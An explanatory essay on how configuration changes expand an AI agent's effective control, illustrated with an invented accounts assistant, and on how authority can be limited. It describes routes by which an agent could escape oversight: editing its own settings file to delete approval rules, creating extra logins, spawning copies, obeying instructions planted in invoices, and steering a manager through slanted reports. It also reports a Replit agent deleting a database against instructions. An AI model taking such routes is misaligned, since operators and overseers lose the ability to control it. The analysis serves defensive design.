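# How configuration changes expand an AI system's control, and how its authority can be limited

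## The parts of an AI system's configuration, and who sets them

A deployed AI system consists of a model and its configuration. The model is a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that turns an input, usually text, into an output. It cannot act on that output by itself. Someone has to supply software that feeds text to the model and carries out the steps it proposes, tools and accounts for that software to use, instructions, a rule about which steps need a person's approval, and processing time. These are all part of the configuration, which is everything about a deployed AI system that people can change without retraining the model. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the system and sets its configuration. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools.

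A model that answers questions in a chat window can run programs on a company's servers without further training once the company connects it to them. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents*, from the developer of the Claude models, therefore treats an agent's behaviour as the product of four layers (model, surrounding software, tools and environment). An agent on a laptop inside a company network can reach different data, with different stakes, than the same agent on a personal phone. European regulation has moved partly in this direction. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, counts copies of a model as different versions if they have access to different tools. The chapter applies only to model developers, but it expects them to consider, as far as they can foresee, the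 software others will build around the model and the computing power it will have in use.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

The most developed vocabulary for these parts comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In a November report, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) single out three factors.

The deployment context is what a system is for and where it runs. An army might use one system to transliterate archival documents and another to help select targets. Both run in the same environment, but only the targeting system works in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context, where a malfunction would have severe effects, and where complexity and lack of time make the malfunction likely to spread before anyone can step in. Their initial list of high-stakes contexts includes critical infrastructure, the military and AI research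 itself.

An affordance is a resource or channel through which a system can affect the world, such as internet access, an email account, or the ability to run code or prompt other AI systems. A permission is an authorisation, recorded in a system's settings, to use an affordance in a certain way. A system can have one without the other. For example, it may be able to read a social media site but lack permission to post. If it has permission to post but no connection to the site, the permission has no effect until someone adds the connection.

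The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, gives nearly the same list: criticality, access and permissions. Its "access" covers what Stix and colleagues call affordances. Stix was also in the report's writing group, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent sources.

Stix and colleagues call the three factors extrinsic because they lie outside the model. The intrinsic factors are capability, meaning what a system can do under ideal conditions, and propensity, meaning what it tends to do in real use. They grant that it would be natural to build a safety framework on the intrinsic factors, but they argue for starting with the extrinsic ones because policymakers can't yet act on the others. The aim is to prevent loss of control, roughly the point at which people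 can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and researchers disagree about which capabilities that would take. Even when they agree on a capability, they disagree about its components, such as whether a system that survives on its own would strictly need to be able to copy itself. They also haven't settled the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic set a threshold for AI research at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind based its threshold on whether use of a model had substantially sped up AI progress. It is also unclear how several middling capabilities add up. An operator can disconnect a tool that the task doesn't need without resolving any of these questions.

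This argument holds up fairly well as an account of what people can do now, but it does not eliminate the intrinsic factors. The effect of giving a model internet access depends on the model's capabilities, so anyone who judges an affordance safe is also guessing about capability. Stix and colleagues concede that tight limits make a system less useful, and that a far more capable system might persuade people to loosen them or find a way to bypass them.

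### Oversight settings, the harness and the compute budget

Oversight settings, another part of the configuration, determine which actions need a person's approval, what the system logs, and who can interrupt it. Stix and colleagues discuss oversight mainly under permissions, reasoning that a system with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its user knowing.

The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It lets an agent keep track of its progress in a long job and resume the work later. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also counts guardrails as part of the harness. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as software and operational configuration, and distinguishes it from the environment in which the task takes place.

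The compute budget is the amount of processing a system may use while working. Operators can measure it in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), running time, parallel copies or money. The European Commission's chapter lists computing power, parallel operation, the level of human oversight and access to tools among its possible sources of large-scale risk.

In practice these parts overlap. For example, a rule that a person must approve each payment is both a limit on a permission and an oversight setting, and part of the harness has to enforce it. The list is therefore more useful as a set of questions to ask about a system than as a list of separate settings.

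An invented example makes this concrete. A small wholesale firm deploys an accounts assistant, an agent that reads supplier invoices and prepares the payments. It starts with this configuration:

| Part | Starting setting |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Supplier invoices in the accounts office of a small firm |
| Affordances | One email inbox; the drafting function of the firm's payment software |
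| Permissions | Read the inbox; create draft payments |
| Oversight settings | The assistant asks a clerk before each payment |
| Instructions | Match each invoice to an order and draft the payment |
| Harness | A simple loop that handles one invoice at a time and keeps no memory between invoices |
| Compute budget | One copy, with a few minutes for each invoice |

### Access, authority and effective control

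A table like this records what the firm decided, which can differ from what the system can actually do. Access is what a system's tools and credentials let it do, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. Authority is what the people it acts for have allowed it to do, in settings or in words. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with a research agent that can construct a valid order to a stockbroker, although its rules prohibit placing orders.

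An instruction in ordinary language gives an agent real authority but leaves the limits vague. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify how much the agent may spend, whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket, or who may see the traveller's passport. The survey proposes a layer of software that turns such requests into named resources, permitted operations, and limits on value and time, but frameworks of this kind were still early research when it appeared. Until they mature, an agent can exceed what its user plainly meant without violating any recorded setting.

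Effective control is broader than either. It includes everything a system can bring about, directly or through other programs and people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues for considering it separately, since a system may have more technical access than its authorisation covers, or may influence the person with the right to decide.

The accounts assistant can have access, authority or effective control without the other two. Suppose the firm gives it a clerk's banking login, which can submit payments as well as draft them, but the bank holds each submitted payment until the clerk confirms it on her phone. The assistant then has access to the submit function but no authority to use it, and as long as the clerk checks properly, it has no effective control over whether the money leaves. It would have only authority if the finance manager's instructions allowed it to correct suppliers'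 bank details in the supplier register but nobody gave it a login for the register. It would have only effective control if, at the end of a busy month, the clerk stopped opening invoices and confirmed whatever the assistant's summary recommended. The summaries would then determine which suppliers get paid, even though the assistant has no authority to decide this and no access to the clerk's phone.

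If the assistant used that login to submit a payment without being asked, it would be taking an out-of-authorisation action, which is one that a system has the access but not the authority to take. The firm could prevent this by issuing a login that only allows drafting. This applies least privilege, an old principle of computer security that a program should get only the access its task requires, for only as long as the task requires it. Least privilege does little about the tired clerk, however, because the assistant's influence in that case does not come from a login.

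### Who sets what

The developer, the company that trains the model, decides what the model can do and often which tools and settings the finished product offers. Some of what looks like configuration is trained behavior, which an operator cannot lock as it could a setting. For example, OpenAI trained its web-browsing agent, Operator, to ask for consent before irreversible steps such as purchases, but Stix and colleagues cite a case in which a user told it only to find the cheapest option and it bought something without asking.

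The operator makes most of the remaining choices: the task, the connected tools, the credentials, the approval rules and the budget. These choices varied widely among the software-building organisations interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). Several safety-critical organisations confined AI to completing code inside components that people had defined. Another organisation let agents help write requirements, code and tests and analyse legal documents, with people mostly supervising. Authority also varied within single organisations. One used autonomous agents to analyse and modernise old systems but left high-stakes architecture decisions to people. The authority a company gives AI therefore often has to be assessed task by task.

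Under the scheme in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a user who assigns a task delegates part of their own authority to the agent, within bounds that the organisation's policy sets. The user can widen that grant later by approving a particular sensitive step. Whoever owns a resource may add limits, as the bank does in the example. Each boundary needs its own decision, so permission for the accounts assistant to read an invoice does not imply permission to send it to an outside translation service.

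Finally, a system can change parts of its own configuration where its settings allow. An agent authorized to delegate can pass work and some of its access to other agents. Stix and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Whoever grants a system these abilities also lets it make some later decisions about configuration. The accounts assistant starts with none of these abilities.

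### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Definitions differ on how severe and lasting it must be. The European Commission's chapter defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not mention recovery. Bengio and colleagues require that a system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible".

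The two definitions lead to different conclusions about a case that Stix and colleagues discuss, in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition applies because nobody had reliably directed the agent, but the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* does not because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues argue against the literal reading, because the European code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and systemic risks must have a significant impact on the EU market. They also criticised the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", for leaving it unclear whether a case with a very expensive recovery would count as loss of control. The 2026 wording includes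 such cases.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and total, with human extinction as the main example. Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. That figure is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion at which a 2011 United States government assessment classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

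Stix and colleagues arrived at these degrees by reading 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Of the 12 concrete enough for a cost estimate, eight fell in the bounded range and four were extinctions. None fell below the threshold, so Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper. This inference is a bit shaky, since people who write scenarios about losing control of AI have little reason to describe low-cost ones. The measure is also flawed because the degrees are meant to reflect both severity and persistence, but the researchers use the same cost estimate for both. A system that did little damage but was very hard to stop would have no proper place in the scheme.

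Most present-day incidents are deviations by this measure. Neither the Replit deletion nor the Operator purchase came close to the threshold, and Bengio and colleagues also distinguish current misbehaviour from loss of control. They argue that the severe scenarios require a combination of three things: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the access and opportunity. Apollo uses the related term "state of vulnerability" for when a system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause loss of control once something goes wrong. Operators directly set only the deployment environment. If the accounts assistant paid a forged invoice, that would be a deviation, and the firm could end it by revoking one login.

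## How added permissions combine into wider control

The wholesale firm keeps the scripts behind its office software in a code repository, a shared store of program files that records every change. The script that converts invoices into a standard format keeps failing on a new supplier's layout, so the firm lets the accounts assistant edit the repository to fix the script. This permission covers only text files, but the firm also has a deployment service, a program that runs every change to the repository on the office server. The service has run under an administrator account for years, so any code the assistant writes into the repository now runs with administrator rights.

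The assistant's extra control comes from how the deployment service works, so a person who examined only the new permission could not have found it. Nobody gave the assistant an administrator login, and its configuration doesn't mention one. If an employee had to read each change and start the deployment by hand, the same permission would let the assistant do little more than propose changes.

### Working out what an agent can reach

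One way to estimate effective control is to list what an agent starts with, list the rules by which some abilities produce others, and apply the rules until nothing new appears. The result is a closure. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, defines it for AI systems. A rule (S, T) means that a system with every ability in the set S also gets the abilities in T. Starting from a set A, the calculation runs in rounds:

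- C₀ = A
- Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with every T whose S lies wholly inside Cᵢ

It stops when a round adds nothing. For the accounts assistant it goes like this:

| Round | Rule that applies | New abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Read the inbox; draft payments; edit the repository |
| 1 | The deployment service runs every change as administrator | Run code as administrator |
| 2 | The administrator account manages records and logins | Change the supplier register; create logins |
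| 3 | A new login can carry the right to submit payments; drafts take their bank details from the register | Submit payments; redirect a draft payment to another bank account |
| 4 | None | None |

The assistant's three abilities have become eight. Without the repository, it starts with two and gains no more. The eight don't include sending money, because the bank still requires the clerk to confirm each payment on her phone. But if she only checks that a payment matches the register, she will confirm a redirected one. Accounting for this would require another rule about the clerk's habits, which are harder to establish than a server setting.

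The first two rounds are a simple chain. Redirecting a payment is different because it requires two abilities, drafting payments and changing the register. Spera's central theorem covers such cases. If a forbidden result f requires both u₁ and u₂, a system with either one alone is safe, but a system with both is not. The proof uses only these three items. Spera concedes that security researchers have studied the phenomenon for decades and claims only to have formalised it for AI agents. Spera works at a company with a provisional patent on the method.

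The risk of a permission therefore depends on which others the system already has. If the firm grants both drafting and the register, whichever it grants second looks like the dangerous one. Spera claims that the gain from adding abilities is submodular, which means that adding an ability to a set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set inside that one. This seems wrong if "gain" means the number of newly reachable abilities. In his own example, adding u₂ to an empty set gains one ability, while adding it to a set that contains u₁ gains two. An operator who expects each new permission to matter less than the last could badly underestimate the effect of a later one.

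### How the number of combinations grows

With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check, so 10 tools make 45 pairs and 20 tools make 190. Adding a twenty-first tool creates 20 new pairs. Order can matter, since reading a confidential file and then sending an email is riskier than the reverse. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a table that marks each ordered pair of tools as allowed, denied or subject to audit. For 20 tools that table has 400 entries, and it would miss dangers that appear only when three tools combine. Twenty tools form 1,140 possible sets of three. A closure calculation avoids most of this counting by working through the rules instead of the combinations, but it requires knowing the rules in advance.

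In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied the risks of combining skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to coding agents. They examined all 211,575 pairs of 651 skills that had each passed an individual safety check. Their scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs because the combined abilities matched one of ten forbidden patterns, such as reading files and sending data out. They deliberately designed the scanner to flag too much. After a person audited 200 of the matches with help from two language models, they estimated that 18.2% of all matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). They project that about 4% of all pairs, or some 8,600, are risky in ways that checking skills one at a time cannot find.

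They also asked models to carry out one such combination, downloading a program and running it. Claude Haiku 4.5 started the download in all 39 trials and ran the program in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control that varied only the installed skills, compliance was highest with no skills installed, so these trials measured the models' willingness more than any effect of the skills. A closure gives an upper limit on what an agent can do, and the model's behaviour determines how much of that it does.

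An agent can pass the permission check on every tool it uses and still produce an unsafe result, for example by reading a confidential document, summarising it and sending the summary outside. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this permission laundering in *ChainCaps*. Their remedy tracks where each piece of data may go, which requires a correct description of what every tool reads and where its output may travel. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) points out that a single wrong description opens an unsafe path, however many others are right. The tool collections in that study ranged from 7 descriptions for one server to 93 for four. If each description had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the smallest collection would contain at least one error about 7% of the time, and the largest about 61% of the time.

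Permissions split between agents can still combine if the agents can pass work to each other. If a firm had one agent that drafts payments and another that maintains the supplier register, a request from the first to the second could redirect a payment. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore proposes analysing the permissions of all of an organisation's agents together, before deployment.

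### The confused deputy

A permission can also become dangerous when an outsider can direct its use. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Hardy, describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics, so it gave the program permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

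Hardy argues that the code for writing the output had been correct and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. To foresee this, someone would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file. He traces the accident to the compiler having two sources of rights, the user's and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one a particular write relied on. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities in the computer-security sense, which are references that both identify a file and permit its use. A user would give the compiler such a reference for the output file, and an ordinary user would have no reference to the billing file to give.

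Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, show the same difference with two Unix commands. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two file names to `cp`, which needs the user's full rights to open whatever files they refer to. `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` passes `cat` two files that are already open, so `cat` doesn't need access to anything else.

The accounts assistant resembles Hardy's compiler in that it uses the firm's permissions while reading text from suppliers. If an invoice contains a request to change the import script, the assistant might use the firm's permissions to make the change for the supplier. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security vendor Semgrep, predicts that AI agents will make such cases more common. An agent is arguably in a worse position than the compiler, which received the user's file name in a separate field. The assistant has to interpret the firm's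 instructions and the supplier's words together as text. Capabilities would also help less here, because the assistant properly has a reference to the repository, and the problem is whose request it follows when using that reference.

### Permissions and effective control

The repository and the compiler both fit a distinction Miller drew in his 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*. A permission lets a program act on something directly. "Authority", by which Miller means effective control, covers every effect the program can cause, either directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In his example, a program called Bob has no permission to write to a password file, but he can send messages to Alice, a program that has permission and writes whatever he requests. Bob therefore controls what the file contains, even though he can't write to it directly. In *Permission and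 Authority Revisited* (2016), Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues proposed formal definitions of both terms for a small programming language.

Effective control depends on how programs behave as well as on who has which permission, and Miller compares several ways to estimate it. The current permissions are easy to look up but falsely reassuring, since they show no link between Bob and the file. An exact answer would require predicting the behaviour of every program involved, which is intractable. An easy and safe alternative is to draw the graph of who can reach whom and assume that every program will do anything its permissions allow. If the graph shows no path from Bob to the file, Bob cannot reach it through the system's official channels. Miller does not analyse hidden channels. But this method also treats many harmless arrangements as unsafe. Miller prefers to take the known behaviour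 of some trusted programs into account, which keeps the estimate safe while wrongly ruling out fewer arrangements.

On the cautious estimate, the accounts assistant might be able to get any payment confirmed, because it sends messages to the clerk. The firm can rule this out for redirected payments, and so use the narrower estimate, if the clerk always telephones a supplier whose bank details have changed. It then has to make sure that she keeps doing so.

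### When the question has an answer

In the 1970s, computer scientists asked whether one procedure could determine, for any system, whether someone might eventually obtain a particular right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and a set of rights in each cell. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, makes a fixed series of changes to the table, such as adding a right, deleting one, or creating a new program or file. For example, a command might let a file's owner give anyone else the right to read it.

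A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that did not contain it. Read literally, this definition would make nearly every useful system unsafe, since owners share files on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing trusted users from the table before testing it.

No procedure can decide, for every system, whether a particular right can leak to a program that lacked it. The proof builds a Turing machine, an idealised computer, out of permissions. A row of programs stands for the machine's memory. Each program "owns" the next, and its rights over itself record the symbol stored at that position. The system's commands for changing permissions imitate the machine's steps, and a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Since no procedure can predict for every Turing machine whether it will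 reach that state, none can predict every leak.

The result still allows an operator to prove that a particular system is safe, and it allows procedures that decide safety for whole classes of systems, as Harrison and colleagues note. Miller and Shapiro argue that the theorem shows only how easily a designer can write rules that make safety undecidable, and they complain that readers often take it to mean that safety is never decidable. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in a proof about the restricted case in which each command makes a single change, but the general theorem still stands.

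*A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) presents a fast test of security under one fixed set of rules, the take-grant model. The model represents a system as a graph of users, programs and files, with arrows for the rights between them. If x has the "take" right over y, x can acquire any right that y has. If x has the "grant" right over y, x can pass its own rights to y. Programs can also create new nodes in the graph and give up rights. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) extends the analysis to rights that someone obtains without the owner giving them away.

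To see whether x can get a right, the test looks for someone who has the right and for a suitable chain of take and grant arrows between the two. The time it needs grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, even if the system can create unlimited new members. The basic test assumes that everyone along the chain cooperates. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes separate rules for information, which can spread without any right changing hands, as when one program writes to a file that another reads. He also reviews the boundary between the cases that have a general answer and those that don't:

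| Restriction on the rules for changing rights | Can a general procedure decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| None beyond the 1976 model | No |
| Rules never delete anything; each tests up to two conditions | No |
| Rules never delete anything; each tests one condition | Yes |
| Each command makes a single change | Yes |
| New programs never get more rights than their creator, and different types of program cannot create each other in a circle | Yes |
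| Take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the graph |

Harrison and colleagues also consider systems that cannot create anything new. A procedure exists for these systems, but it may be far too slow to use.

In the take-grant model, anyone who can edit the code that a service runs effectively has a take right over that service, so the assistant in the repository example can take the administrator's rights from the deployment service. However, the model is cruder than real systems and cannot express a rule such as "only after a manager approves".

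When an agent can write and run code, nobody can predict in general what its programs will do. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, argues that predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action is equivalent to Turing's halting problem, and concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. That conclusion goes too far, because an operator can assume that the agent might write any program and then check what the account running those programs can reach. If the account has no network connection and nothing else will carry data out for it, no program it runs can send a file to an outsider. The drawback, which Miller identified, is that this approach treats a harmless spreadsheet macro and a deliberate attack alike. But the assumption is quite realistic for an agent that can run arbitrary code, because it can write new tools that nobody listed in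 its configuration.

### Permissions that change permissions

Some permissions let an agent change its own configuration or another agent's, so a correct analysis of the system may be out of date a day later. The operator should assess such a permission as if it already granted everything those changes could allow.

The clearest example of an AI system widening its control is one that can edit its own settings. The rule that the accounts assistant must ask a clerk before each payment is a line in a settings file. If that file is in the repository, the assistant can delete the line, so every limit in the file holds only as long as the assistant leaves it alone. The bank's confirmation step would still apply, because the bank enforces it outside the repository. Some settings are harmless to change, such as the date format in the assistant's reports, because they don't affect any of the rules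 that determine its control.

Creating credentials makes a mistake harder to undo. If an assistant has created a second login, it keeps its access after the firm revokes the first, until someone finds the second. New accounts can also defeat checks that require two people. If the repository accepts a change only after a second account has approved it, an assistant that can create accounts can supply that approval itself.

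An agent can widen its control by starting other agents, even if none of them has more rights than it does. Suppose the firm allows each agent to draft 20 payments an hour. An assistant that starts 50 copies of itself can have them draft 1,000 an hour, far more than the clerk can check. Rules that allow agents to delegate only narrower permissions help limit the spread of rights, but they don't limit this kind of growth.

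Letting the assistant approve requests can remove a safeguard without anyone noticing. The firm might let it approve small purchase orders to save the manager time. The assistant already matches each invoice to an order, which protects the firm because a forged invoice has no matching order. Once the assistant can also approve orders, a forger only has to mislead the assistant. If the requests are for access to software, the assistant can widen other agents' permissions or its own.

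Administrator control goes further than any of these because it lets an agent install a script that grants access under conditions the agent chooses. Doing so changes the rules as well as the entries in the table, so a proof of safety under the old rules no longer applies.

### Routes that an agent has not found, and advice that people follow

The assistant may never discover that the repository deploys automatically. It still has a route to administrator control, but calling this effective control stretches the term, since the assistant can't deliberately use a route it doesn't know about. It makes sense for the firm to count the route in its planning anyway, because a more capable model could find it later, or the assistant could learn of it from a supplier's email, without any change in permissions.

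An agent with no permission to change anything is a harder case. Suppose the firm has a second agent that can only read the accounts and write a monthly report recommending which suppliers to drop, and the finance manager has followed every recommendation for a year. This agent is in the same position as Bob, and as the accounts assistant was when the tired clerk confirmed whatever its summaries recommended.

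If the manager has agreed with the agent for a year, she may have checked every recommendation and found it sound, or she may have stopped reading past the first line. The record would look the same either way, so it doesn't prove that the agent controls the decision. Whether it does depends on how she would respond to a bad recommendation, which the firm could test by slipping a few deliberately wrong ones into the reports and counting how many she catches. The test would probably show that the agent has partial control. For example, she might drop any small supplier on the agent's word but question a recommendation to drop the largest, in which case the agent effectively controls only the decisions about small suppliers.

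This concept of control doesn't cover every source of information people act on. People set the heating by a thermometer, but a working thermometer can show only one reading at a given temperature. The agent could write many different reports from the same accounts, and the manager could not easily tell which were slanted. A simple sales forecast falls somewhere in between, so the concept has no sharp boundary.

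To limit this influence, the firm would have to change how the manager uses the reports, for instance by having her look at the accounts and make her own choice before she sees the recommendation.

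## How the harness and larger compute budgets change what a model can do

The firm can make its accounts assistant more capable without changing the model or granting any new permissions. It could pay for more processing on each invoice, or change the harness so that the assistant keeps a record of how it handled earlier ones.

Researchers were measuring such gains before today's agents existed. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it differently and picking the best of several answers. They compared the techniques by compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. For most of the techniques, the gain was more than fivefold. Some involved further training, so they were not purely changes of configuration.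 In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) cites a gain of about tenfold on certain science and mathematics tests for reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. More recent studies measure the effect of configuration more directly by running one model under several budgets or harnesses.

### What extra processing buys

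With more compute, a model can reason for longer before it answers, which helps it break a problem into steps and catch its own mistakes. It can try again after a failure and keep working through more steps, running programs and reacting to the results. The operator can also run several copies at once.

Long runs depend on the harness because a model can read only a limited amount of text at a time. One common solution is compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of its record with a summary and continues.

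The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the tokens agents needed for 289 software and hacking tasks with the time a skilled person would take. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs on the order of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's task. Those rough figures imply a thousandfold increase from a minute to an hour, but AISI also reports a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, under which a task 60 times as long should need at most 60 times as many tokens. Either way, longer tasks need more tokens, so an agent with a small budget runs out on the longest tasks first.

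### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, that chance is 40% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. When p is 1%, it is 10% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. An agent that fails on nearly every attempt can therefore become fairly dependable if its compute budget allows enough attempts.

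The formula overstates the benefit when attempts tend to fail together. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows how large the error can be. It presents a test of 68 unsolved mathematical problems, in which a model gets one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the first run.

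*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports how often Astra solved each problem. Astra solved one problem in six of six attempts, another in four of four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed all 172 attempts on the other 56 problems. Overall, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If Astra had a 7% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, we would expect it to solve about 13 of the 61 problems at least once. It solved only five, because its successes were concentrated on a few problems. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much repeated attempts will help on a particular task.

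Even so, a few failures don't prove that a problem is out of reach. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by late October, many of them in a large release of proofs from OpenAI. That list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't show how many Astra would have solved with more money.

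Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise which ones succeeded. Epoch could check them automatically because the models wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check each proof. Without such a check, someone has to find the right answer among the wrong ones.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues let six models submit answers repeatedly, either with a signal showing whether each answer was correct or with only a neutral acknowledgement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with the signal and 9.3 without it. Even the lower figure is generous, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most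 of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Without the signal, models also tended to stop exploring, and on four of the five benchmarks more than 90% of these runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

Extra attempts will probably help the accounts assistant repair an import script, because it can test each repair on last month's invoices. It has no comparable test of whether a new supplier is honest, and fifty answers from the same model could all share the same mistake.

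### One long run or many short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget. The table shows that comparison and the gain from raising the budget above the level typical of published tests.

| Benchmark | Gain from a larger budget, in points | Success with one long run | Success with ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 (from 1 to 10 million tokens) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
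| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 (from 64,000 to 5 million) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 (from 7.3 to 10 million) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.3 (from 16 to 30 million) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 0.3 (from 16,000 to 10 million) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems. For HealthBench, the last two columns count answers that scored above the median. For every benchmark, the final column applies only if someone can pick out the successful run.

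The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because they are measured from the budgets in published tests, which already allow millions of tokens. Using a one-million-token starting point, AISI's summary reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks. On HealthBench, by contrast, models stopped improving within the usual small budget.

Splitting the budget helped most on questions that a model can answer in one short attempt. On FrontierMath it helped only when the total was near ten million tokens, which left each of the ten runs about a million. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, suggest that this is because the number of tokens a task requires varies fairly little from run to run. If a task takes about two million tokens, ten runs of one million will mostly fail together. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2026), in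 *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue more generally that some problems consist of steps that each depend on the last, so adding parallel workers cannot replace doing the steps in order. Newer models also gained less from splitting. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower success rate on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

Copies can also divide a job between them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a 2025 paper from Google researchers, reports that a group of agents with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent on work that divides easily, such as financial reasoning. On step-by-step reasoning, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse. For the wholesale firm, copies would probably speed up the matching of 500 separate invoices but could make it harder to trace one error through a year of accounts.

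### The same model in two harnesses

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test on the same day. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before each move:

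| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but at maximum effort the adapter still scored 98.6% against the standard harness's 62.7%. Even with no reasoning effort, the adapter beat the standard harness at its best setting by 34 points.

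The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compacts the record when it grows long. On the games solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, so its effect did not come from higher token use.

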